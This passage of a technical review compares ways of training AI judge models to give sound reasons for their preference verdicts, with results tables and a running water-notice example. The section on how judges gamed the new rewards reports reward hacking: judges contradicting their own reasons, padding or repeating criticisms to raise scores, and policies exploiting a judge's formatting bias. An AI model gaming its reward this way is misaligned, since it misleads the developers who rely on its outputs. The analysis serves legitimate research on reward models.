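To compare these choices on the four water notice rollouts, suppose the rationale that cites the wrong day and the broken word limit scores 0.75, and the two unsound rationales with right verdicts score 0.1 each. Under the multiplied reward, the four rollouts receive 0.75, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. These rewards have a mean of 0.2375 and a standard deviation of about 0.299, which give the advantages in the third column. The other columns assume that only the first rationale passes the RM-NLHF and R-Align checks, and that $\lambda$ is 0.5.

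| Stated reason (verdict) | Verdict-only | Multiplied | R-Align | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong day, word limit (right) | +0.58 | +1.72 | +1.73 | +1.15 | +0.98 |
| Warmer tone (right) | +0.58 | −0.46 | −0.58 | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| False claim about street names (right) | +0.58 | −0.46 | −0.58 | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Better organised (wrong) | −1.73 | −0.80 | −0.58 | −1.61 | −1.67 |

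(The table applies the same GRPO formula to every reward so that they can be compared. In practice, EnGRICH only subtracts the mean, which changes the size of its advantages but not their signs, and R-Align uses PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of the group's average.)

The multiplied reward and R-Align now discourage the two unsound rationales, even though their verdicts were right. The two bonus methods still encourage them, but less than the sound one. Even RM-NLHF's largest possible bonus would only lower the unsound rationales' advantage to zero in this group.

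The stricter methods also have drawbacks. R-Align penalises a right verdict with a rationale the meta-judge rejects as much as a wrong verdict. If the meta-judge rejects every rationale for a pair, every rollout gets zero reward, and the reward no longer separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Both strict methods also discourage good reasons that no annotator wrote down.

Rewarding reasons can also help where verdict-only GRPO stalls, because rationales may still earn different rewards when every verdict in a group is right.

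### Gains in verdicts

The clearest gains come from the multiplied reward. Wang and colleagues trained each judge on HelpSteer3 twice, with the same pipeline and only the reward changed. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Test | 14B, verdict-only | 14B, multiplied | 30B, verdict-only | 30B, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 55.8 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 73.4 |
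| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 72.3 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 77.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| RM-Bench, maths | 92.6 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

The 14B judge got about 32 more of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right, which is too large a gain to be explained by the choice of test pairs. The 30B judge's gain of 22 pairs is less certain. Neither figure accounts for variation between training runs.

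Over half of the extra correct verdicts on JudgeBench came from knowledge questions, where the criterion is plainly correctness, though open-ended chat improved too. If verdict-only training mainly failed to teach judges which criteria to use, we would expect the largest gains in chat. The multiplied reward therefore seems to have also improved how the judges applied a criterion. This would make sense if matching the annotators' reasons requires pointing to a specific fault, since the judge has to find the fault first.

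RM-NLHF's average gain is smaller than reported. Wang and colleagues report that the rationale bonus raised their 7B judge's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. But the seven scores they print for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. Scores still improved on every benchmark, from 0.4 points on a test of creative writing to 3.2 on RewardBench 2.

Judges trained with R-Align came within a point of the verdict-only judges in verdict accuracy on two of the three tests, HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference. On the third, RewardBench 2, R-Align raised the 14B judge's accuracy from 88.1% to 92.0%.

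### Gains on the measure being trained

Rationales improved more than verdicts, but much of this improvement is on the measure that training rewarded. With the multiplied reward, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose 12 points, from 0.2505 before training to 0.3718. The judge recovered about 1.6 of the average 4.37 human reasons per pair, up from 1.1. On creative writing, which the training data didn't cover and which had different annotators, consistency rose only 1.4 points, from 0.2385 to 0.2526. With 207 pairs, a change that small could easily be noise.

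The multiplied reward looks better when compared with verdict-only training, which had lowered consistency on creative writing to 0.1677. The judge trained with the multiplied reward scored 8.5 points higher. On unfamiliar material, the reward apparently prevented a decline without teaching the judge to find more of what people notice.

Part of the gain on HelpSteer3 could also come from memorization. When Hong and colleagues cleaned the dataset, they found that about 918 of the 1,553 validation pairs were exact copies of training pairs, and they removed the copies before training their own judges. In a study that left them in, a judge rewarded for matching the annotators' reasons could have learned those reasons for some test pairs, while a verdict-only judge could have learned only the labels.

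In Wang and colleagues' count of flaws, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to another rose to 62% under verdict-only training. With the multiplied reward, it fell to 0.05%, far below its level before training, and 98.7% of reasons cited concrete evidence. This change in style is partly a matter of format, since a judge trained against lists of faults can learn that praise is never rewarded.

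RM-NLHF changed the wording in a similar way. Its judge wrote "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" more often than a verdict-only judge did, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" less often. It also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with the verdict-only judge's 1,633. More specific language helps a reader, but we can't tell from word counts whether the criticisms are true.

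R-Align greatly reduced spurious correctness. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts with inadequate rationales:

| Test | 8B, verdict-only | 8B, R-Align | 14B, verdict-only | 14B, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 44.6 | 34.6 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| PPE-Preference | 47.4 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro's overlapping roles matter more here than in the test of verdict-only training, because it also wrote the references for the training data. Lai and colleagues also chose GPT-OSS-120B as the training meta-judge because it agreed best with Gemini. The judge may therefore have partly learned to produce rationales like Gemini's. The HelpSteer3 result is again the most convincing, because its references were drawn from human comments. For training pairs that had only a label, Gemini wrote the reference to fit the label, so R-Align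 rewards the judge for reproducing Gemini's post hoc justification.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid explanations, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models from different companies rarely fail the check. That is reasonable for most pairs, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed it on about 12% of their correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, and some of the failed rationales may give good reasons that differ from the reference.

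### How judges gamed the new rewards

A judge can also exploit a reward for its reasons. When Wang and colleagues dropped the verdict from the reward and rewarded only matching reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. On the water notice, such a judge could point out B's wrong day and excessive length, earn the full reward and still choose B.

RM-NLHF includes a milder version of this experiment, in which the judge could earn the bonus even when its verdict was wrong. The average fell by only 0.6 points (using the corrected figure of 63.4% for the full method), but late in training the judge's agreement with the human critiques stalled or declined. Wang and colleagues conclude that a rationale should earn credit only when the verdict is right.

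They also saw judges game the score. Their first version used recall, the share of the human arguments that the judge recovered. The judge learned to produce many criticisms, since some would match, and its benchmark scores fell while its training reward rose. F1 discourages this because every unmatched argument lowers the score. But in longer runs, the judge began repeating the same criticism over and over. Its outputs became extremely long, and the rationale reward rose while the verdict reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition first.

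The judge could exploit the other methods' formulas in similar ways. In the multiplied reward, each human reason can match only one of the judge's reasons, so repeating a reason earns nothing. But there is no penalty for adding reasons to the end of the list, and each might match a human reason. The judge has to list a fixed number of reasons in the consistency test, but Wang and colleagues set no such limit during training. They don't report a large increase in extra reasons, though a longer training run might produce one.

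EnGRICH's score has a different gap because it counts only the claims in the rubric. If a rationale correctly covers the wrong day and the word limit but falsely adds that B leaves out the street names, that claim lowers the score only if it contradicts something in the rubric. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the whole rationale is true.

### Stretching a small supply of human critiques

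Most preference datasets contain labels but no reasons. Wang and colleagues had human critiques for about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs, and nearly all the rest had only labels. To test rewarding reasons where critiques exist and verdicts alone elsewhere, they split HelpSteer3 in half and hid the critiques for one half. This mixture did worse than rewarding verdicts alone throughout, which they attribute to conflicting signals.

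Their remedy is a second model, MetaRM, which reads the request, both answers and the judge's rationale, and predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have produced. It learns from the pairs with critiques and supplies the bonus for the others. If $\hat{R}$ is its prediction, a right verdict earns

$$R = 1 + \max(0,\ \hat{R}-1)$$

The judge's writing changes during training, so a MetaRM trained only at the start becomes less accurate. Updating it at every step worked better. For a judge built on Llama 8B, the average over seven benchmarks was 61.7% without MetaRM, 62.7% with a fixed one and 63.6% with an updated one. In the split experiment, updating the MetaRM worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair.

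MetaRM also became unreliable without a verdict check. When it alone set the reward for pairs without critiques, a Qwen judge did slightly better than before, but the Llama judge's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%.

MetaRM reduces each critique to a number, so the judge can learn that a rationale was poor but not what it missed. EnGRICH keeps more of the information by turning critiques into rubrics. Li and colleagues used 12,000 answer pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. A large Qwen model converted the critiques into rubrics, and a rubric-writing model learned to produce similar ones from the request and the two answers, without seeing the critique or the label.

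The rubric writer keeps training alongside the judge. Each rubric it writes scores the same set of rationales, and the writer is rewarded more if the rubric ranks them correctly. When a pair has a human critique, rationales with right verdicts should rank above those with wrong ones, and within each group, those closer to the critique should rank higher. When a pair has only a label, rationales with right verdicts just need to outscore those with wrong ones. Most pairs have only a label, so for them the rubric writer is still trained on verdicts, and its rubrics could reward a claim that merely tends to accompany the winning answer.

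EnGRICH also uses its rubrics when all eight verdicts in a group are wrong, which would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. The program picks one of the failed judgments at random and shows it to the judge again, along with the rubric and a note on which claims the rationale covered, omitted or misstated. The prompt doesn't reveal the label or that the verdict was wrong. If the judge now reaches the right verdict, the new judgment replaces the old one in the group. The update then makes the judge more likely to write that judgment unaided.

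EnGRICH averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks with a judge built from Google's Gemma3-12B. Removing the rationale reward lowered the average to 68.2% and raised the share of right verdicts with flawed rationales from 17.1% to 25.8%. Removing guided revision lowered the average to 69.3%. Freezing the rubric writer after its initial training on human critiques, so that it no longer learned from the judge's own outputs, lowered the average most, to 66.7%. This was slightly below the 67.4% of a verdict-only judge, so the gain depended on that continued training.

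Li and colleagues also retrained judges with two of the earlier rewards. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Multiplied | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Neither of the earlier methods clearly beat verdict-only training here. This is a useful warning, but not a fair test of the multiplied reward. That method needs human reasons, so it used only 12,000 pairs, a fifth of what the others had. Matching verdict-only training on the smaller model with so little data could even count in its favour. The judges were also smaller than those in the original study of the multiplied reward, and the researchers trained only small add-on modules (adapters) instead of the whole models. No other group has yet tested EnGRICH's own advantage of about three points in the same way.

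### Learning from the annotator's reason, token by token

Hong and colleagues avoid grading altogether. Their judge, which did better than a verdict-only judge in chat, factuality and focus, learns by self-distillation, in which one model plays both teacher and student. The student sees the request and the two answers and writes a judgment. The teacher is the same model with one addition to its prompt, the annotator's one- or two-sentence reason. At each token of the student's judgment, the program compares the probabilities that the two assign to every possible next token, and moves the student towards the teacher. With $s_t$ for everything up to token $t$ and $z$ for the annotator's reason, training minimises

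$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t,z)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero where the student's and teacher's predictions match and grows as they differ. If the student is about to write "layout" as its main criterion for the water notice, a teacher with "B gives the wrong day" in its context will assign a higher probability to "accuracy", and training will correct the student at that word.

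The signal concentrates where the judge chooses its criteria. In the 102 judgments that Hong and colleagues examined, the passages naming and defining criteria made up about a sixth of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the total divergence. The names of the criteria alone made up 0.4% of the tokens and accounted for 11.1% of the divergence.

Training on every token turned out to be a mistake. The researchers sort the tokens by how the annotator's reason changes the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy $H$:

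$$\Delta H_t = H(\text{student at } t) - H(\text{teacher at } t)$$

Suppose the student gives four words equal probability while the teacher puts 90% on one word and 10% on another. The student's entropy is 1.39 and the teacher's is 0.33, so $\Delta H$ is +1.06. The researchers call this sharpening. In one example, the annotator had written that an answer "correctly includes" something, and the teacher put 97% of its probability on "Correctness", where the student's probability had been divided among several words. If the two distributions are swapped, $\Delta H$ is −1.06, which is called spreading. In an example about judging a story, the student put 83% on "Originality", but the annotator had asked for factually verifiable details, and the teacher divided its probability among words such as "Correctness", "Error" and "Fidelity".

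The method keeps only the 30% of tokens with the lowest $\Delta H$ in each judgment. Hong and colleagues argue that sharpening teaches the judge to repeat a particular word from the annotator's reason, while spreading weakens a premature choice and leaves several suitable criteria open. This should help most on subjective requests, where the choice of criterion can decide the verdict.

The results support keeping these tokens, if not every step of the explanation. The table gives the 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy, averaged over RM-Bench and RewardBench 2:

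| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 80.3% |
| Self-distillation, all tokens | 80.2% |
| Self-distillation, random 30% | 79.6% |
| Self-distillation, 30% with the highest $\Delta H$ | 79.2% |
| Self-distillation, 30% with the lowest $\Delta H$ | 82.5% |

Using every token brought no overall gain because scores rose in chat and factuality but fell in mathematics and safety. Keeping the lowest 30% recovered part of those losses and raised chat further, from 76.7% to 80.5%. The 4-billion-parameter judge also improved in the subjective categories, gaining 9 points over verdict-only training in chat and 8 in factuality. The chat figures come from only 129 requests, which limits their precision.

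The evidence for choosing 30% is weaker. Keeping 70% of the tokens gave an accuracy of 80.6% and keeping 50% gave 80.7%, both barely above using all of them, but accuracy rose by almost two points at 30%. A steady effect would probably have shown up sooner. The researchers did find that the judge trained on the selected tokens used a wider range of criteria than the one trained on all of them, as they would expect from their explanation.

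This judge scored 87.8% on RM-Bench, about the same as the 30B judge trained with the multiplied reward (87.1%). It did better in chat (80.5% against 74.9%) and worse in code (80.1% against 84.4%). The starting models differed slightly, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that self-distillation mainly improves the choice of criteria, while matching specific faults also trains the judge to find them.

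Self-distillation has no rationale score to game and needs no meta-judge, but it needs written feedback for every training pair, and the student learns little from vague feedback. The feedback needn't come from people, and the researchers also tried rubrics that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each pair. An annotator's reason usually shows the teacher which answer won, so it could steer the student towards criteria that suit the winner, as can also happen when a teacher explains a known label. Hong and colleagues measured verdicts and the variety of criteria, so it is unknown whether the claims in the rationales became more accurate.

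### Do the better reasons decide the verdict?

None of the five studies shows that the judges' verdicts depend on the improved rationales. Showing this would have required changing a trained judge's reasons and checking whether its verdict changed, but the studies' main evidence is verdict accuracy and agreement with references.

The rewards also don't require the judge to base its verdict on the reasons it gives. A judge that picks answer A for its plain style, then lists the other answer's wrong day and broken word limit, gets the same reward as one that picks A because of those faults. The rewards do encourage this indirectly, since style will mislead the first judge on other pairs, and a judge that follows sound reasons should be right more often. But the connection between reasons and verdicts can be loose. In the run that rewarded reasons alone, the judge learned to write what the annotators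 wrote and still gave contradictory verdicts.

The gains on JudgeBench are the best indirect evidence that better reasons led to better verdicts. The two runs differed only in the reward for reasons, and the run with that reward gave better verdicts on questions unlike most of the training data. But the same gains would appear if the training made the judge better at spotting errors as it read the answers, and this improved the rationale and the verdict separately.

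EnGRICH's guided revision comes closest to a causal test, because the judge receives new information about its reasons and sometimes changes its verdict. But Li and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't assume guided revision works better than sampling again, and with two possible verdicts a second attempt may be right by luck. A rubric claim such as "Response B gives the wrong day" also strongly hints at the winner, even though the prompt hides the label. A fairer test would revise the same failed judgments three times: with the correct rubric, with no rubric, and with a rubric that attributes B's faults to A. If the verdicts depend on the reasons, the correct rubric should produce many more right verdicts than no rubric, and the altered rubric should produce fewer.

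## Can consistency checks replace reference rationales?

Rewarding the content of a rationale usually requires a reference rationale. References written by people are expensive, and those written by models may themselves be post hoc justifications. Consistency checks don't need a reference, because they compare a judge's outputs with each other or its rationale with its verdict.

### Swapping the answers

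The simplest check shows the judge the same two answers in the opposite order. Whitehouse and colleagues compared the J1 variant that earned a reward only when it was right in both orders with the ordinary version, which earned a separate reward for each verdict. Results for the 8B judge, in per cent, were:

| | PPE-Correctness, separate | PPE-Correctness, joint | JudgeBench, separate | JudgeBench, joint |
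|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original order | 59.2 | 58.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| Right in the swapped order | 58.4 | 58.2 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Right in both | 39.1 | 43.9 | 42.0 | 45.4 |
| Right in neither | 21.5 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 28.5 |
| Verdict changed with the order | 36.8 | 28.7 | 27.7 | 26.0 |

(The "neither" row follows from the three rows above it.)

The joint reward made verdicts more consistent, but on PPE-Correctness it did not make them more accurate in a single order. The share of pairs that the judge got right in neither order rose by almost 6 points, slightly more than the rise in the share it got right in both. Many verdicts that had changed with the order had become consistently wrong. On JudgeBench, the judge went from doing better in the original order to doing better in the swapped one, so the reward may have replaced one position preference with another.

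Whitehouse and colleagues got better results by changing the task. They trained an 8B judge to score each answer separately, so answer order could not affect its scores. It ranked 53.8% of PPE-Correctness pairs and 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs correctly, and gave both answers the same score in fewer than 10% of pairs.

### Agreement among repeated judgments

A judge's own votes can also stand in for the preference label. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, sample eight judgments of each pair and count a verdict for A as +1 and a verdict for B as −1. They add the average of these votes to the average of the labels that the program gave the same pair earlier in training. The sign of the sum is the new label:

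$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} y_j + \text{average of earlier labels}\right)$$

Suppose three rollouts on the water notice choose A and five choose B. The votes average −0.25. If the earlier labels were A, A, A and B, they average +0.5, so the sum is +0.25 and the new label is A. The three rollouts in the minority earn +1 and the other five get −1. A rollout that agrees with the label can earn a further 0.1 if its rationale is among those most similar to the rest, as measured by embeddings.

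Average accuracy over five benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| GRPO with human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Current votes only | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current and earlier votes | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Current and earlier votes, similarity bonus | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The full method slightly outperformed training on human labels. Liang and colleagues say that it needs no human annotation, but they first used human labels to find and remove every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the label.

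They also report that the program's labels agreed with the human ones 80.25% of the time at the start and 91.5% after 320 steps. This is surprisingly high, because the most accurate model in Lai and colleagues' comparison agreed with only 79.9% of the labels in the HelpSteer3 test, and the filter had removed the pairs that this judge found easiest. Errors in the labels did little damage, since retraining without the mislabelled pairs changed the average by only 0.2 points.

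The similarity bonus rewards resemblance, whether or not the shared reasons are true. If seven rationales praise B's layout and an eighth mentions the error in the day, the eighth is the best. When Liang and colleagues instead rewarded the less similar rationales, the 4B judge's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 50.6% on JudgeBench but rose from 80.3% to 81.2% on RewardBench, so the evidence for rewarding similarity is a difference of about 19 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs.

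In one of their examples, the verdict improved more than the rationale. A user asks whether "the NHI" takes a top-down or bottom-up approach. Answer 1 describes national health insurance in general, while answer 2 assumes that the user means Taiwan and explains "bottom-up" as funded by premiums. After training, the judge identified the unstated assumption and switched to answer 1, which matched the label. But it still called answer 2 accurate, although "bottom-up" normally describes where decisions are made, not who pays.

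### Agreement between rationale and verdict

Verdict-only training can also separate a judge's conclusion from its verdict. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a judge of answers about images and often saw it conclude that response 2 was better, then output "1". They added a second model to check whether the two agreed. With $c$, $k$ and $f$ equal to 1 for a right verdict, a consistent rationale and a correct format, the reward is

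$$R = c\,(1+0.5k)+0.5f$$

A correctly formatted output receives a reward of 2 if its verdict is right and consistent with the rationale, 1.5 if it is right but inconsistent, and 0.5 if it is wrong. As in RM-NLHF, the output gets the consistency bonus only if its verdict is right. *Video-R2* (2025) supports this precaution. It describes a model that answers questions about videos, and rewarding the model separately for agreement between its reasoning and its answer clearly lowered its accuracy.

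This check only compares the rationale's conclusion with the verdict. It would pass a judge that chose A because B supposedly leaves out the street names, even if B includes them. It can also miss a judge that ignores its own evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* examines cases where judges gave one-sided verdicts on claims with mixed evidence. In most of them, the judge had just listed evidence against its verdict.

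### DECERT, step by step

Sun and colleagues check the whole argument with a method called DECERT, which creates training data from the soundness, coverage and support scores described earlier.

They start with about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer3. GPT-4o writes three judgments of each pair and Qwen3-8B writes five, all in a fixed format with observations about both answers, a winner on each criterion and a final verdict. The criteria have preset weights. For general requests, these are 30% each for correctness and following instructions, 25% for completeness and 15% for clarity.

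A language model then splits each rationale into individual claims and arranges them in a graph that shows which claims support which. In the water notice example, "the notice gives Friday" and "B gives Thursday" would both support "A is more accurate". The model must not add reasons that the judge left out.

A verifier scores each claim from 0 to 1, and each criterion takes the score $s_k$ of its weakest claim. With weights $\omega_k$, soundness is

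$$\prod_k s_k^{\,\omega_k}$$

If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and scores 0.9, while completeness has a weight of 0.4 and scores 0.1 because of the false claim about street names, soundness is about 0.37. A criterion the judge never mentions counts as 1, so a judge could score well by saying very little.

Coverage discourages this. GPT-4o-mini reads the request and both answers, but not the judgment, and lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison, each with an importance from 1 to 3. For example, it might list the wrong day (3), the word limit (3) and the unrequested formatting (1). If its claims are sound, a rationale that fully covers the day and partly covers the length then scores (3 + 1.5) / 7, or about 0.64. The list serves much the same purpose as a model-written reference rationale, although GPT-4o-mini writes it without seeing the label.

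Decision support puts the worst-case support for the verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the rationale places accuracy (weight 0.6) between 0.2 and 0.6 in A's favour, and presentation (weight 0.4) between −0.5 and 0.1, where negative values favour B. The worst case for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = -0.08$$

The score is (1 − 0.08) / 2 = 0.46. A score below 0.5 means that B could still win under the rationale. If the judge also shows that B's advantage in presentation is at most 0.1, the second range narrows to between −0.1 and 0.1. The worst case becomes 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, and the score rises to 0.54, which secures the verdict for A. The score rises because the judge limited how much B's presentation could count, without finding any new merit in A.

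The quality of a rationale is the geometric mean of its three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the quality zero. When the eight judgments include both right and wrong verdicts, DECERT pairs the best judgment with the worst, always ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. When all the verdicts are right, it pairs the best rationale with the worst if their quality differs by more than 0.25. It discards pairs of answers on which every verdict is wrong. This produces about 8,000 contrasts, roughly 3,000 of them between judgments with the same verdict. DECERT first trains the judge to imitate the best judgments, then trains it on the contrasts with DPO.

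In one such contrast, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A gives the correct figure, 6.62 hours, and answer B makes a conversion error and gets about five minutes. Both rationales support A, but one identifies the error, while the other calls five minutes "factually correct" and favors A for its conventional rounding. The first rationale's overall score is 0.98 and the second's is 0.49.

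However, both score a perfect 1 for decision support. Under the formal definition, a conclusion that rests on a false claim should leave its criterion open and lower the score, but in practice the judge's stated conclusions seem to have been accepted.

### Gains from DECERT

Sun and colleagues compared DECERT with judges trained on the same data but selected only for right verdicts. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

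| Test | Llama 8B, verdict-only | Llama 8B, DECERT | Qwen3-8B, verdict-only | Qwen3-8B, DECERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| JudgeBench | 39.1 | 42.6 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

The JudgeBench gains amount to 12 or 13 pairs. The Qwen judge also beat R-Align's 8B judge, which learned from reference rationales, by 3.4 points on each test. This shows that a judge can do well without human-written references, but not that references are inferior, because the two judges learned from different data by different algorithms.

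On HelpSteer3, training raised the share of pairs that the Llama judge got right in both orders by 14.8 points, from 45.2% to 60.0%. The Qwen judge gained 9.3 points, reaching 62.9%, without any reward for consistency under swapping. But the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders also rose, from 14.3% to 18.5%, much as J1's did. The gains also include what the judges learned from labels and from GPT-4o's judgments.

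An ablation isolates the effect of adding contrasts between judgments with the same verdict to verdict-only training. The additions raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that the Llama judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. Extra training data alone probably doesn't explain this gain. When Sun and colleagues combined the three quality scores with an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, the share was only 43.0%, lower than with verdict-only training. The ranking of rationales evidently matters, and the method is rather sensitive to how that ranking is calculated.

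To test the scores themselves, they damaged 2,000 judgments in three ways and counted how often each score fell noticeably. Detection rates, in per cent, were:

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Key issues removed | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

The three scores detect different faults. However, adding a true remark about a strength of the losing answer lowered the combined score in 16.5% of cases, so the training may slightly discourage candour.

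The evidence from human annotations is indirect. On the human reasons that Wang and colleagues extracted from HelpSteer3, the trained judge scored 0.2624, well above the 0.2212 of the judge trained without the same-verdict contrasts. DECERT never trains on those reasons, so this is good evidence that its scores reflect something people care about. But on 500 pairs with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini's lists included only 29% of the issues that people had noted. A judge can therefore get a perfect coverage score while missing most of what a person would mention, and it gets no credit for finding a real fault that isn't on the list.

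### A good argument need not be the cause

DECERT calculates its scores from the request, the two answers and the judge's text, so, like rewards for matching human reasons, it can't tell whether the reason a judge gives is the one that led to its verdict. A judge that picks A for its plain style and then cites the wrong day can score as well as one that picks A because of the wrong day. If both write the same text, no improvement in the scoring could distinguish them.

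Contrasts between judgments with the same verdict may even teach a judge to write better defences of choices it has already made, since only the argument varies. The judge's verdicts improved, which suggests it learned more than that, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that its rationales reflect how it decides.

They ran one experiment that goes beyond reading the text. They edited an answer so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the rationale changed to match. The share of the Llama judge's rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. The rationales therefore respond to the answers. But the verdict could respond to the answers without relying on the rationale, and testing that would have required editing the rationale.

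Researchers have disagreed before about what such tests measure. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests based only on a model's outputs show whether the model is self-consistent, not whether its explanations accurately describe its inner workings. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the output, we have learned something about how the model decides. Both points apply to swapping two answers, which reveals whether the verdict depends on their order but not whether it depends on the rationale.

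Agreement checks also miss any stable bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, and finds two judges in commercial use that almost always repeated their verdicts but had a severe position bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) warns that a preference for the first answer can remain after averaging over repeated trials.

Swapping the order of two answers exposes a position bias, but not a preference for something that moves with the answer, such as its length or label. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as a language model's, and their justifications never mentioned the labels. Adding more judges doesn't help if they share the bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of a text's wordiness had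 a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

Training on votes can strengthen such a bias. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer in 70% of its rollouts. With eight independent rollouts, the longer answer wins the vote 81% of the time and ties 14%. When it wins, ConsistRM would reward the judge for the preference it started with.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change when a small edit alters that quality. A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass every swap test and be perfectly self-consistent, but its verdict would not change if someone corrected the day in answer B without changing the answer's length. Agreement with human labels is also weak evidence against such shortcuts, because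 a model that saw only surface features of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

A developer could instead try to make the verdict depend on the rationale. One way is to reward causal importance, as Yu and colleagues did with puzzles. Another is to show the judge only its recorded evidence when it decides, much as Proof-Before-Preference does. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tests the second approach on two commercial judges and three datasets, with 500 comparisons from each dataset. Agreement with human preferences fell, and verdicts changed more often with the order of the answers. Asking for structured evidence in a single step, with the answers still in view, caused neither problem. The judges' notes presumably left out useful information, although the procedure changed several things at once.

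### When the argument is enough

One can reply that a checkable argument is useful wherever it came from. A mathematical proof is valid even if its author guessed the theorem before looking for a proof. Someone choosing between the two summaries can check "B gives Thursday, but the notice gives Friday" against the notice in a few seconds, without knowing why the judge preferred A.

This is persuasive when someone checks the argument in a single case and acts on it. An editor can use the rationale to correct answer B, and a developer can send verdicts that lack a sound argument to a human reviewer. A plain factual error in one answer also makes it harder for a biased judge to defend a wrong verdict honestly.

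When each answer has merits, though, a judge can defend either one with true statements, so the reader also needs to know how good the opposing case is. A developer could have the judge argue for the answer it rejected and score both arguments with DECERT's checks. If they scored about the same, the original rationale would be little reason to trust the verdict.

Anyone who wants to predict the judge's next verdict, audit it for bias or correct its mistakes needs to know its actual reasons, not just a good argument for the verdict. If the judge chose A for its plain style, teaching it to read dates more carefully won't change its verdict when the plainer answer has the wrong date. The actual reasons also matter when a judge supplies rewards for training, because the policy learns from whatever determines the verdicts and nobody reads most of the rationales.

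## Do bad rationales harm the models that a judge trains?

A bad rationale can't harm a policy directly, because the policy never receives it. When Lai and colleagues train a policy, the judge compares each of the policy's answers with a reference answer that another model wrote in advance. The reward is +1 if the judge prefers the policy's answer and −1 otherwise. Two judges that always gave the same verdicts would therefore train the same policy, even if their rationales differed.

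A judge can harm the model it trains only through its verdicts. If the judge prefers answers with bullet points, the model gets more reward for using them and writes more of them. A rationale that praises the bullet points reflects this faulty criterion but doesn't cause the harm, and rewriting it after the verdict wouldn't change the reward. A false claim in a rationale can do harm only when the verdict depends on it, as when a judge miscounts the words in a good answer and rejects it for being too long.

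### How equally accurate judges can train different policies

Suppose two judges each get 75% of a benchmark's pairs right. The first recognises the better answer but errs at random on a quarter of the pairs. The second always picks the answer with more formatting, which happens to be the better one in 75% of the pairs.

Both judges then train a policy to summarise the water notice. The reference summary has a heading but no bullet points, and it says only that the water will be back "later this week". A summary with the right day is therefore better than the reference, and one with the wrong day is worse. The average rewards are:

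| Policy's summary | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong day, plain text | −0.5 | −1 |
| Right day, plain text | +0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong day, bullet points | −0.5 | +1 |
| Right day, bullet points | +0.5 | +1 |

The policy can raise its reward only by getting the day right under the first judge, and only by adding bullet points under the second. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two judges because it counts errors but doesn't measure whether a policy could learn to trigger them.

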